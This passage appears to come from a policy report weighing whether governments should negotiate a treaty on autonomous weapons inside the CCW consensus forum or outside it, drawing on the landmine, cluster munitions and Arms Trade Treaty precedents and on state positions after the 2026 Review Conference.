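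The calculation leaves out a strong treaty's influence on states that don't join. The landmine and cluster munitions conventions show that this influence can be real but is easily reversed. The calculation also leaves out enforcement. Sandoz points out that the CCW's partial limits on mines were hard to verify because armies could still legally buy and use some of them. Under a complete ban, any stockpiled mine is evidence of a violation.

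An independent treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have much less clear rules than the landmine convention. Most of its supporters want the two-tier approach, which would leave many autonomous weapons legal, so inspectors who found a drone in a warehouse could not conclude that its owner had broken the treaty. To make the rules equally clear, campaigners would need a ban on a recognisable group of weapons, such as those that target people.

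Speed is a better argument for leaving the CCW. Both independent processes took less than a year and a half, while the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. But the Arms Trade Treaty, negotiated in New York under a consensus rule, took more than three years, so moving to the General Assembly would not save time unless governments also agreed to decide by vote.

Governments could also pursue rules inside and outside the CCW at the same time. After the cluster munitions process began in Oslo in 2007, the CCW's parties agreed that November to "negotiate" a proposal of their own. The Oslo process had probably put pressure on the CCW by giving states that wanted weaker rules a reason to produce some. In 2026, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" for autonomous weapons.

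In 2011 the CCW failed to adopt a draft protocol, supported by the United States, that would have restricted older cluster munitions but allowed many others. About 50 states rejected it because they feared it would undermine the ban they had already won outside the CCW. Supporters of a strong treaty can therefore also use the veto, and in this case they left the main producers without even a weak rule.

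### What governments said after November 2026

Reports from the two days after the Review Conference name no government that had decided to leave the CCW process. In an appeal quoted by Anews, the ICRC urged states to act on the October vote but did not propose a forum. Løvold, a campaigner, wrote more directly that states would now have to seek rules elsewhere. The Cyprus Mail reported that some observers and former military officials also thought governments should be ready to consider this.

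The governments most likely to lead a new process had just chosen to stay in the consensus forum. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Brazilian diplomat who told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. Starting an outside process immediately would also let opponents say that these governments had never intended to honour the compromise.

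These countries would struggle to attract larger arms producers. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye had resisted binding rules. France preferred a mixed text, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

Britain, France, Germany and Japan would matter most to a treaty made outside the consensus forum. All four joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions even though the United States refused, but none joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would cover several advanced armies and many of the companies that supply them if these four joined, but without them it would include few of the countries able to build the most capable systems.

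Stop Killer Robots has been flexible about where to negotiate. Its *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) defended the CCW as an important part of international law and condemned attempts to undermine it, but considered a binding treaty more important than the forum. The campaign could therefore support an Article 8 conference as a first attempt, since it would be open to every state and any protocol would remain part of the CCW. If that attempt failed, governments reluctant to negotiate elsewhere would also have a clearer reason to do so.
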